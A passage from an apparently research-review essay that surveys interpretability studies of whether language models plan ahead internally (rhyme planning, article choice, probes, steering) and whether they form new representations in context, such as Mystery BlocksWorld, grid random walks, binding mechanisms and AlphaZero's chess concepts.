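the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Sampling from the model as often as one likes can reveal at most the factors on the right. One program might work out the entire valve design on reading the prompt, store it and consult it for every token. Another might store nothing and work out afresh, at each token, which designs still fit the text so far. If both arrive at the same probabilities, they write the same texts equally often, and no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

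Real models have a limited number of layers, and redoing the whole design for every token would be wasteful, so it is reasonable to expect them to store some of it. But this expectation depends on assumptions about what a model can compute in one pass and what training rewards, so it needs evidence from inside the model.

Behavioural tests can still rule out some explanations. An experimenter could ask for a complete parts list first and forbid any additions afterward. If the list reliably contained the lamp, a gel that responds to both light and heat, and reagents that give off heat when they react, the model could not have been choosing parts merely because they suited the topic. To check how much the list itself contributes to the design, the experimenter could give it to a fresh copy of the model and ask for a design. If the copy usually produced the same pulsing valve, the first model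 might also have listed promising parts before working out what to build with them.

A plan's lack of novelty also doesn't show that the model failed to represent it internally. A model that proposes the same bridging idea for the hundredth time may have represented every step in advance. Chen and colleagues found that models tend to write a narrow range of plans, but this finding is compatible with rich internal planning or with none.

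Output tests are most useful for choosing which cases to examine internally. An ideal case would be a working plan that a model wrote in one attempt, without written reasoning or feedback, and whose training data and activations researchers could examine. In the available evidence, different cases meet different conditions. The most impressive plans came from Station and GPT-5, which had many rounds of feedback and rely on commercial models whose activations and training data are closed to outside researchers. Researchers have mostly tested models with searchable training data, such as OLMo, on stories, lines of poetry and household puzzles.

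## Do language models plan ahead inside, and how far?

The clearest internal evidence of planning comes from rhyming verse. The last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before and make sense after the words leading up to it. A model could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Both methods can produce the same poem, but the activations contain the rhyme word before the line begins only if the model picked it first.

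### Rabbit or habit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhymes. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers had expected the model to improvise. Using an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activity as features, they traced what led it to write *rabbit*. Much of the influence came from the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate endings, *rabbit* and *habit*.

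The researchers then suppressed the *rabbit* features at the line break, and the model ended its line with "a powerful habit" instead. Earlier words in the line changed too. "Like a" leads more naturally to "rabbit" than to "habit", and when the researchers traced back from *like*, they found that the *rabbit* features had promoted features for comparisons.

In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and added a feature for *green*, taken from a different poem. This changed the ending only when they did it at the line break, which fits the fact that the planning features were active only there.

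They also injected *rabbit* and *green* into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. With *green* injected after a first line ending in *light*, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One *rabbit* injection produced a line about "a timid hare", so the feature probably represents some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

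This is good evidence that Haiku can choose a word about a line ahead and write towards it, but much weaker evidence about how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan. They also estimate that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and present their cases as existence proofs.

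### A definition with two conditions

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rhyme result into a definition of latent planning. Suppose a model has read n tokens. It is planning for a token or concept t if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to output t at some position n + k, where k > 1.
2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write a context that suits t.

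The second condition is harder to meet than the first. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent *Austin*, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing *Austin* two tokens later. That would meet the first condition but not the second, because the word in between, *is*, is predictable without knowing the capital, so the representation of *Austin* did not influence it.

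The choice between *a* and *an* is a convenient test of planning because it depends on a word that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", then filtered and corrected them by hand. They gave the resulting 458 descriptions to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest models always continued with *a*. The largest produced *an* in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the models in between improved with size.

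Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, features for *accountant* were active before the article, and they activated other features that promote *an*. Setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to write *an* where it had been right. Multiplying them by five made *an* much more likely where the model had been wrong. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but boosting random features did not help. These changes had little effect on *a*, which the models write by default.

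The researchers tested whether the planning features raise the score of *an* only because the vector for *accountant* resembles the vector for *an*, which would involve no planning. When they froze all the other features so that the planning features could act on the output only directly, most of the effect disappeared. The resemblance therefore doesn't explain most of it. A model might also treat *an accountant* as one long word, but that explanation works less well for a second task, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is" or "there are" before the number that remain. The smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog". They had subtracted correctly but hadn't used the result to choose the verb, so a model can work out a later word without using it to choose an earlier one.

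The same models did worse at planning whole lines. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines for couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme for about 60% of them. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition.

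For the second condition, they removed the last word from both the new line and the original one, and tested which led to the new rhyme more often. With the intervention still running, the model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either. The intervention had changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme any more likely.

### Do all models plan their rhymes?

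Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, come to a more generous conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and report implicit planning in all of them. Their intervention needs no features. For two rhyme sounds, say those of *sick* and *pain*, they average the activations at the end of many first lines of each kind and compute

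s = 1.5 × (average for *pain* lines − average for *sick* lines).

Adding the vector s to the activation at a single token of a new line ending in *sick* steers the model towards a rhyme with *pain*. In most models, this produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymes correctly without steering.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model the second line of a couplet by itself, without its last word, and had it fill the gap. Only the line's remaining words could suggest the rhyme. For example, the model had originally ended "And stood for years, enduring every" with *trick*, to rhyme with *brick*. All 23 models supplied the right rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, they supplied its new rhyme at similar rates.

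The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the wording helped a model they were already pushing towards the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues removed every other source of help, so their test can detect much smaller effects. Beating chance doesn't require a plan for the whole line, either. A model that settles on the phrase "in the night" three words before the end has written a lead-in to *night*, even if it wrote everything before that without a plan.

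Both teams found signs of such short plans. In the larger Qwen-3 models, features that detect that a line is about to end direct attention back to the rhyme sound. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four examples to two attention heads (components that copy information between tokens), which mostly influenced the output towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few features for specific words, such as *night*, that were active shortly before the word. Boosting such features in the middle of simple stories sometimes led a model to write "in the night" or "a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the results contained the word, made sense and had adapted the wording to fit. Most open models probably plan only the closing phrase of a line.

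The strength of the evidence for planning also depends on where steering works. Steering succeeded in all 23 models at the last word of the first line, the word to be rhymed with, but changing the activation there is almost the same as changing the prompt. A model that attends to a word such as *pain* whenever it needs a rhyme has kept a record of the constraint, but it may not have selected a rhyme in advance. Steering at the line break is better evidence of a plan because the line break has no sound of its own. Steering had a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

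Ma and Rui found the same divide by swapping activations between couplets. When they replaced every layer's activations at the line break, Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme in 67% of samples. The figure was never above 7% in the 13 other models they tested. These included smaller Gemma models and a Llama model more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, so size alone does not explain the difference.

The rhyme depends on the activation at the rhyme word up to about layer 30 of Gemma's 62 layers, and on the activation at the line break after that. Five attention heads do most of the copying from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads copy changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the effect of overwriting the entire activation at the best single layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

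Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. They also measured whether the ending had the new sound, not whether it was a particular word. Gemma-3-27B might therefore move only the sound to the line break and select the word later, whereas Haiku represented specific words in advance.

### A smaller model improvises, then plans some of its code

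In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, researchers gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. It completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as planning, a feature had to point to a later token, and subtracting the feature early on had to change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the output. No feature met these criteria. The features for *habit* mattered only at the last step, when cues about sound and compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select the word. The text of the two couplets does not show that Gemma improvised its rhyme while the other model planned one.

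The researchers ran the same test on 60 short programming problems that the model solves correctly. They classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to write code that sorts pairs of items by their second item. While choosing a comma, it already had an active feature for the *1* that it would write eight tokens later to select the second item. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

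Code is closer to a scientific plan than verse is, because a wrong early step can ruin the result. Models can also plan badly when writing code. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), the version of the model without instruction training had active features for both a correct and an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect one. Suppressing the features for the incorrect formula made it write the correct one. This version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems.

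One of the examples is doubtful, though. The study places the plan for the tetrahedral formula at the word *find* in the request. That word appears to come before the request names the tetrahedral number, and a transformer's activation at one token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Suppressing a feature at that point did affect the formula, but the feature can't contain a plan for a problem that the model has not yet read. So besides passing a causal test, a representation of a plan has to occur at a point where the model has the information needed to make that plan.

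### Whole answers, paragraphs and chains of reasoning

Studies of longer spans mostly use probes. Dong and colleagues used them to predict six properties of a coming answer from activations at the end of the prompt: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story, the option the model would pick in a multiple-choice question after explaining itself, whether that answer would be correct, and whether the model would take the factually right side on a given statement. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, for instance when trained on school arithmetic and tested on harder mathematics. Within each model family, the probes worked better on larger models.

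Dong and colleagues also tracked two of the properties through the answer. The probes predicted the animal well at the start, less well in the middle, and better again just before the model named it. They interpret this as an overall plan, then a stretch of local writing, then a final phase in which the outcome becomes clear. The early accuracy could also come from cues in the prompt, which fade from the activations as the answer turns to other things.

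The decoder that Pochinkov and colleagues trained usually recovered the subject of the coming paragraph but seldom its details. This is unsurprising, because a model that has just finished one paragraph would need to have information about roughly what comes next to start another. Still, it is evidence that models represent topics much further ahead than a line of verse.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* compresses blocks of activations into a small set of codes, which avoids training a probe for each fact. It then measures the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for later parts of the output. The shared information extended beyond the next token on tasks that required looking further ahead, but stayed close to it on tasks that depended on local syntax.

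The researchers also looked for branch awareness, in which a model keeps track of valid alternatives to the answer it gives. The models preserved information about correct continuations that they never wrote, much as Haiku had both *rabbit* and *habit* available. Tracking alternatives would be useful for designing an experiment, where a good plan often comes from comparing several. But the method averages over many prompts, so it cannot show a particular plan, and they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

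Even when language models reason in writing, they seem to plan only a short way ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models' activations throughout their written reasoning on 12 kinds of task. In one task, the model counts through a string of digits in writing to determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Until the last digit, the probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer was about chance. At the last digit, it rose above 90%. On easier tasks, such as general knowledge questions, the activations gave some early indication of the answer, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan.

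However, a model can have a plan without knowing the answer. Someone who sets out to count digits knows the procedure before the result, as does someone who designs an experiment. The probes tested for the final answer, the length of the reasoning and the next few tokens, but not for the procedure, so the model may have represented the procedure all along.

### Is it a plan or only predictable text?

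Hanna and Ameisen object to Dong and colleagues' view that a successful probe is enough to show planning, because some very simple systems would then count as planners. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has predictable future output, and so does one that always prints the same word, but neither plans anything.

The best evidence for Dong and colleagues' view is that their probes transfer between datasets and predict far better than the models themselves do. When asked how long their answers would be, base models gave estimates that bore almost no relation to the actual length, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better. The models may have plans they can't report, but each probe was also trained on many examples of how long its model's answers tend to be, while the models had no such training in forecasting their own answers.

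Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal stories causally. They first repeated the probe experiment, and the probe again worked well for Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used. They then took a prompt that led to one animal and replaced its last token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that led to another animal. If the probe had found a plan, the second animal should have appeared in the story. It did in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they tested, and the original animal usually stayed.

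They also point out that nothing in these stories requires planning. For example, one model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage. *Small* and *curious* would suit a kitten just as well, so the model could have chosen the animal only when it wrote *fox*.

This refutes the inference from the probe but does not show that the models had no plan, because the researchers replaced the activations at only one position. The models could still attend to every earlier token in the prompt, as the Qwen models do to retrieve a rhyme sound.

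Sampling several answers to the same prompt would help to settle such cases. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same each time, and chance enters only when the model picks tokens. So if a model writes about a fox in one sample and a bear in the next, it can't have chosen either by the end of the prompt, although it may have had both as candidates. Dong and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the prompt determined the whole answer. Every property of the answer was therefore predictable from the prompt in principle, whether or not the model planned ahead.

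Their results are best read as showing that models do some of the computation relevant to an answer before they begin it. Ma and Rui's control experiment suggests that even this depends on the kind of text. In ordinary prose, linear probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, where the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break, the probes did much better.

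### From a word to a design

The studies differ greatly in what the model had to hold in advance.

| Study | Content held in advance | Distance | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A noun or a number | The word after next | Interventions |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Candidate rhyme words | One line of verse | Interventions |
| Maar and colleagues | A rhyme sound or the answer to a question | A few words to a line | Interventions |
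| Ma and Rui | A rhyme sound | About eight tokens | Interventions, successful at the line break in one model of 14 |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | One token of a program | Eight tokens in the sorting example | Interventions |
| Xu and colleagues | The final answer | The last step or two on the hardest tasks | Probes |
| Pochinkov and colleagues | The topic | One paragraph | Decoding |
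| Dong and colleagues | Length, number of steps, an animal, a choice | A whole answer | Probes |

There is causal evidence that language models plan single words and sounds up to about a line ahead. For anything longer, the planned content is vague and the evidence is mostly correlational. A written experimental design can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its parts depend on one another throughout.

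The content was also familiar, since every model has read about rabbits and accountants many times and has chosen between *a* and *an* millions of times in training. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan piecemeal, acquiring a separate mechanism wherever planning improves their predictions enough to justify the resources it takes. Maar and colleagues' findings support this, because the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the same model answers questions. If planning is piecemeal, success with rhymes is weak evidence that a model can plan an experiment.

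However, most of these studies found more planning in larger models, and all the models they tested are much weaker than the ones that now produce new proofs. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that newer training methods might encourage planning. In ordinary pretraining, the training text supplies the correct next token at every step, so a model is not penalized for failing to prepare for a later word. A model trained by reinforcement on its own answers has to continue from its early mistakes, which can lower its reward. Neither point is a direct measurement of planning in the stronger models, but both make it risky to assume that a limit found in a small open model still holds for them.

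Several of these tests also look only for plans that a single token can identify. In the valve case, they might detect *light* and *heat* but not which one opens the valve.

An experimenter could adapt the *a*/*an* test to look for that relation by asking the model for the laboratory procedure first and the explanation of the valve afterward. If light opens the valve, the procedure should begin by keeping the apparatus dark until everything is in place, which would be a mistake if light closed the valve. The first instruction would depend on a relation the model has not yet stated, just as *an* depends on *accountant*. If swapping the roles of light and heat in the activations at the end of the prompt reliably changed that instruction, the model would have planned with a relation and not just a word.

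## Can a model form an internal representation it did not learn in training?

The planning experiments used only familiar words in their ordinary senses, but an original plan may give a familiar word an unfamiliar role or depend on an idea that has no word yet. A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so any new representation has to appear in its activations, in a form those weights can use.

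### Stacking blocks in a scrambled vocabulary

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can form an internal representation it did not learn in training. The study used BlocksWorld, a standard planning puzzle with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. The player can hold only one block at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top of it. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps these rules but replaces the vocabulary with unrelated words. In one version, *attack* means pick up, *succumb* means put down, *overcome* means stack and *feast* means unstack. The prompt gives the conditions and effects of each action in the same scrambled vocabulary, so a model can still work out a plan, but knowing the usual meanings of the words won't help.

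The researchers tested QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length in writing. It solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles and about a third of the scrambled ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of similar size without that training, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the scrambled ones. QwQ's written reasoning averaged about 16,000 tokens on the scrambled puzzles, compared with 3,600 on the ordinary ones.

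The researchers then wrote 14 more vocabularies, and accuracy varied widely between them. QwQ solved 48% of the puzzles when the actions were *whisper*, *banish*, *entangle* and *unmask*, but only 5% when they were *plant*, *harvest*, *nurture* and *prune*. The gardening words form a coherent story, which seems to make their usual meanings harder to set aside. QwQ did best (65%) when the actions were random strings of letters, but only because it recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld and translated the strings. The researchers left that vocabulary out of the internal analysis.

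To see how the representations changed, they averaged the activations for each action word over its recent mentions, and repeated this every 200 tokens. They subtracted the mean for all four actions from each average, which left what distinguished that action from the others. This let them compare *attack* in one vocabulary with *illuminate* in another, since both mean pick up. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action became more alike across vocabularies, and those for different actions moved apart. The change levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and began to chain them together.

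The next step was to test whether the refined vectors help the model. The researchers collected them from 40 solved puzzles, at the 7,000-token mark, and added them to the reasoning on 100 other puzzles between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever a scrambled word came up, they replaced its activation h with

h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the refined vector for that word, and then rescaled the result to the original length. They also tried a version of v averaged across all the vocabularies, which should cancel most of what is specific to any one set of words.

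In the original scrambled vocabulary, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, and to 44% with the averaged vectors. However, those figures come from the vocabulary with the largest gain and the best of four layers. Across 14 vocabularies, three of eight comparisons showed statistically significant gains, of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and none of the three would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

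The controls gave mixed results. At layer 20, random vectors of the same size slightly lowered accuracy, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain there. In the first ten layers, random vectors also helped, perhaps because they blurred the misleading meanings. In a smaller test, the researchers gave each word the refined vector of a different word. This hurt performance in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors encode which action is which, but from layer 30 onward the mismatched vectors helped about as much as the correct ones.

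Two other interventions support the main claim. When the researchers overwrote the activations with the averaged vectors, accuracy was higher with the correct assignment than with a shuffled one. Subtracting the refined vectors left accuracy 2.9 points lower than subtracting shuffled ones, with a standard error of about one point. But the model stayed reasonably accurate even when a single vector replaced every action, so it must get much of the information it needs from elsewhere in the text.

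QwQ's special training doesn't seem necessary for the refinement. When QwQ's base model processed QwQ's reasoning, its representations changed in much the same way. QwQ's advantage is that it generates the long text over which the change occurs.

It is less clear how new the refined representations are. They resemble the ones QwQ forms in ordinary BlocksWorld, and picking things up is a familiar idea, so *attack* may simply have come to stand for a role the model already knew. But the resemblance was close to zero at the start of the ordinary puzzles and grew as the model reasoned, so the shared representation is probably not the everyday meaning of *pick up*. It may encode what the action does in this puzzle, which the model has to work out even when the actions have their ordinary names.

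### A grid that exists only in the prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* that representations can rearrange to match a structure that no training text contains. Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted their method. Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird*, *milk* and *sand*, at random on a four-by-four grid. The prompt listed the words visited on a long random walk from neighbour to neighbour, without describing the grid, and the model had to continue with a valid next step.

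The activations for each word in Llama-3.1-8B were averaged, and the averages were plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough steps, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. In another test, the words lay on a ring, with *apple* and *orange* on opposite sides. The points for these two words were still close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

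To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply, which suggested that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

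The new arrangement did not always replace the words' old meanings. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model still did well on the task once it had enough context.

Park and colleagues also shifted the activation of the latest word along the two main directions to where another word belonged on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new location in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the shift. They call the method rudimentary, and the two directions don't explain everything the model does.

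*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If *bird* followed *apple* earlier in the walk, the model can predict *bird* when *apple* appears again. Every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, so this rule always gives a valid answer, and the model doesn't need to represent the grid to use it. Transformers are known to do this with two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information from each word to the next, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word last time.

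Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. When Arditi disabled the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell from about 90% to 40%, but the grid remained. Disabling 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy to about 30% and also broke up the grid.

Copying could produce the grid by accident. Each word's activation picks up a trace of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. Over many visits, the average for a word becomes roughly

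ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours of i),

where eᵢ is the word's original vector. Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors and got a clear grid. The explanation is incomplete, since previous-token heads work from the first word and the grid appears only much later, as Arditi acknowledges.

jackransome's blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* repeated both experiments and deleted the three directions that hold most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas deleting three random directions had no effect. The model therefore uses something in those directions, but it might not be a map. The previous word on a walk is always a valid next step, so a trace of that word alone would help the model answer.

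### Can the model use what it has rearranged?

A better test is a task that copying can't solve. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models a random walk on a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it. Words two steps apart never follow each other in the walk, so the model has to use the grid's layout.

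All four models did poorly, with their best results around 40% on the smallest grid. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt included every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule from examples. They had trouble applying it to a layout they had to infer, even though their activations reflected that layout. By the time the same words appeared in the examples, the models' activations had lost much of the grid structure.

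Another experiment made an even smaller change, moving the walk from the model's reply to the user's message. The models reliably predicted a valid neighbour when they only had to continue the walk in their own reply, but often failed when they had to begin a new reply, although their activations reflected the grid equally well in both cases. Lepori and colleagues call such representations inert, meaning that an observer can decode them but they play no causal role in the model's response.

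Models that reason in writing did somewhat better. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, along with a smaller version of each. Some did reasonably well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the coordinates. Outside researchers have no access to the models' activations, so they can't tell whether the activations reflected the grid.

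Models can use representations they form from the prompt, but they may need practice. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) tested models on a task in which the correct responses to several stimuli all switch at once. After one unexpected result, a model that understands this can infer that the other responses have switched too, instead of relearning each one. Base models made this kind of inference in 16.2% of sessions. After training on many sequences from similar tasks, they made it in 76.1%, and their activations represented the current rule more abstractly.

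A model could therefore represent the valve's whole cycle while reading its own description of it, yet fail to use that representation a page later when it has to say what happens if the lamp goes out.

### Recording that light opens and heat closes

To represent the valve design, a model can use its existing meanings for *light* and *heat* and only needs to record which one opens the valve. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways language models could keep such a record.

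Feng and Steinhardt (2023) suggest in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that the record consists of matching tags, called binding IDs. In the valve case, the activation for *light* would combine the content *light* with tag 1. The activation for *opens* would also carry tag 1, while those for *heat* and *closes* would carry tag 2. If this is right, replacing the activation for *light* with one from a different text should preserve the binding, as long as the tag is the same. Swapping the positions of the activations should also leave the pairings unchanged. The tags carry no information about content, so they would work just as well for two things that never appeared together in the model's training data.

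Later studies found that the tags largely follow the order in which a text mentions things. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt in which box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries. When asked about box B, the model retrieves the second fruit because B was the second box. This information about order forms in the middle layers at the words for the boxes, then moves to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to answer.

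Order alone becomes less reliable as the number of pairs grows, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two other mechanisms that could work alongside it. In the lexical mechanism, the model looks for the word in the question, such as *heat*, and retrieves whatever the text paired with it. In the reflexive mechanism, the word to be retrieved supplies a pointer back to itself. This route is indirect because attention can only look backwards, so an earlier word can't store anything about a later one.

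An apparatus whose parts each have several relations would need more than a single tag per pair. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* found evidence of a two-part address in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The texts described several objects, each with several properties, such as where it was made and where it was designed. The activations for the properties fell into a grid, with one axis for the object and the other for the relation. If a text described a valve and then a pump, *light* might be in the cell for "first object, first relation" (what opens the valve) and *heat* in the cell for "first object, second relation" (what closes the valve).

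The model appears to answer a question by taking one coordinate from the object and the other from the relation, then looking up the property in that cell. The study tested this by shifting the relation coordinate one step, which lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the next cell. Disturbing the activations along these axes reduced accuracy sharply, while doing so along random axes had little effect. In the valve case, an experimenter could make the same shift and check whether the model now treats heat as what opens the valve.

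Until the model starts writing about the valve, however, there is no order of mention to record. The model would have to assign the tags some other way, or first outline the design in its written reasoning, where the ordinary mechanisms would apply.

A model can bind a new pair only if it builds pairs from their parts instead of storing each one as a unit. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests for this with DISCOVER, a method that learns to approximate a network's activations from items and their roles. Certain pairs are left out of the examples DISCOVER learns from, and it is then tested on those pairs. It succeeds on networks built to combine items and roles systematically, and fails on networks built without systematic binding. To apply this test to the valve example, one would leave out every case in which light opens something.

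Any such test has to cover enough of the model's activity. *A Bag of Concepts?* found that probes could read who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but not from the part that the J-lens reads.

### Chess concepts that people had not used

AlphaZero offers stronger evidence that a neural network can represent ideas missing from human records. This chess system from Google DeepMind learned by playing against itself, without human games. It combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning with a search that explores possible continuations.

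Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that lead AlphaZero to choose one plan over another. They started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that its search had rejected. They then looked for the simplest vector v that scores the chosen line at least as high at every step:

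minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations after t moves of the chosen line and the rejected line, respectively. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which is small when most of them are zero. If AlphaZero chose a line in order to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the resulting vectors were useless or applied to a single position, so the researchers tested whether the concept each one represented could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. They kept a vector only if training on its examples helped more than training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

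They then filtered for novelty. They collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. A concept's novelty score is

(error when rebuilding v from human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero directions).

A concept passed only if the score was positive however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

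Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles seen in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
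| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth grandmaster's gain was one puzzle out of 16. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied random positions, so some of the improvement could be luck or general practice with AlphaZero's style.

In one of the concepts, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated the bishop, where the grandmaster would have developed it directly. Provoking a weakness this way is a familiar idea. The plan was unusual because the weakened pawn would make a queen sacrifice work several moves later, and the sacrifice would bring a lasting positional advantage instead of an immediate attack. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine known chess ideas in ways that go against human principles.

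AlphaZero differs from a language model in several ways that limit what can be carried over.

| | AlphaZero | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Its own games | Human text, then feedback on its own answers |
| Measure of success | The result of the game | Clear for some proofs and programs, rarely for an experimental design |
| What it sees | The complete position | A request that may leave out important facts |
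| Rejected plans to compare with | Supplied by the search | Have to be sampled or taken from written reasoning |
| Reference for human ideas | Human games it did not learn from | Largely its own training data |

The novelty filter that Schut and colleagues applied to AlphaZero is hard to reuse on a language model. They looked for what AlphaZero's games contain that human games do not. A language model learned most of its features from human writing, so it has no separate experience to compare with human data, except perhaps the answers it produced during reinforcement learning.

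AlphaZero also learned its concepts in training, over a great many games, before the researchers extracted them. The study shows that training can create features for ideas that no human has recorded, but not that a network can create one while producing a single answer.

### New combinations or new features?

Novel plans may require only new combinations of features the model already has, or some may require a feature it did not have before.

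A new feature can be hard to tell apart from a new combination of learned ones, because any d independent directions in a d-dimensional space can be combined to produce every vector in it. Every new representation is therefore trivially a combination of old ones. The distinction is useful only if the combination is limited to a few features. If a few known features account for an activation and its effect on the output, the model has combined what it had already learned. If they leave part of the activation unexplained and later steps depend on that part, it is reasonable to call it a new feature.

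Most of the evidence from language models fits the first reading, that new representations are combinations of learned parts. Binding mechanisms form new combinations, and the refined vectors in Mystery BlocksWorld resemble those from the ordinary puzzle. The grid of Park and colleagues may also be a combination, made of old word vectors with their neighbours mixed in. AlphaZero's concepts passed a test for directions that human games lack, but many of them were also unusual combinations in chess terms.

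Within a single answer, a model is also more likely to combine representations it already has than to form new ones, because its later layers respond to activations according to weights fixed in training. A direction with no previous meaning would have no useful effect on those layers. Attention partly avoids this limit because it compares activations with one another, so an arbitrary vector can serve as a label that helps the model find the text explaining it. The word *attack* may work this way in Mystery BlocksWorld, pointing to the action's stated conditions and effects.

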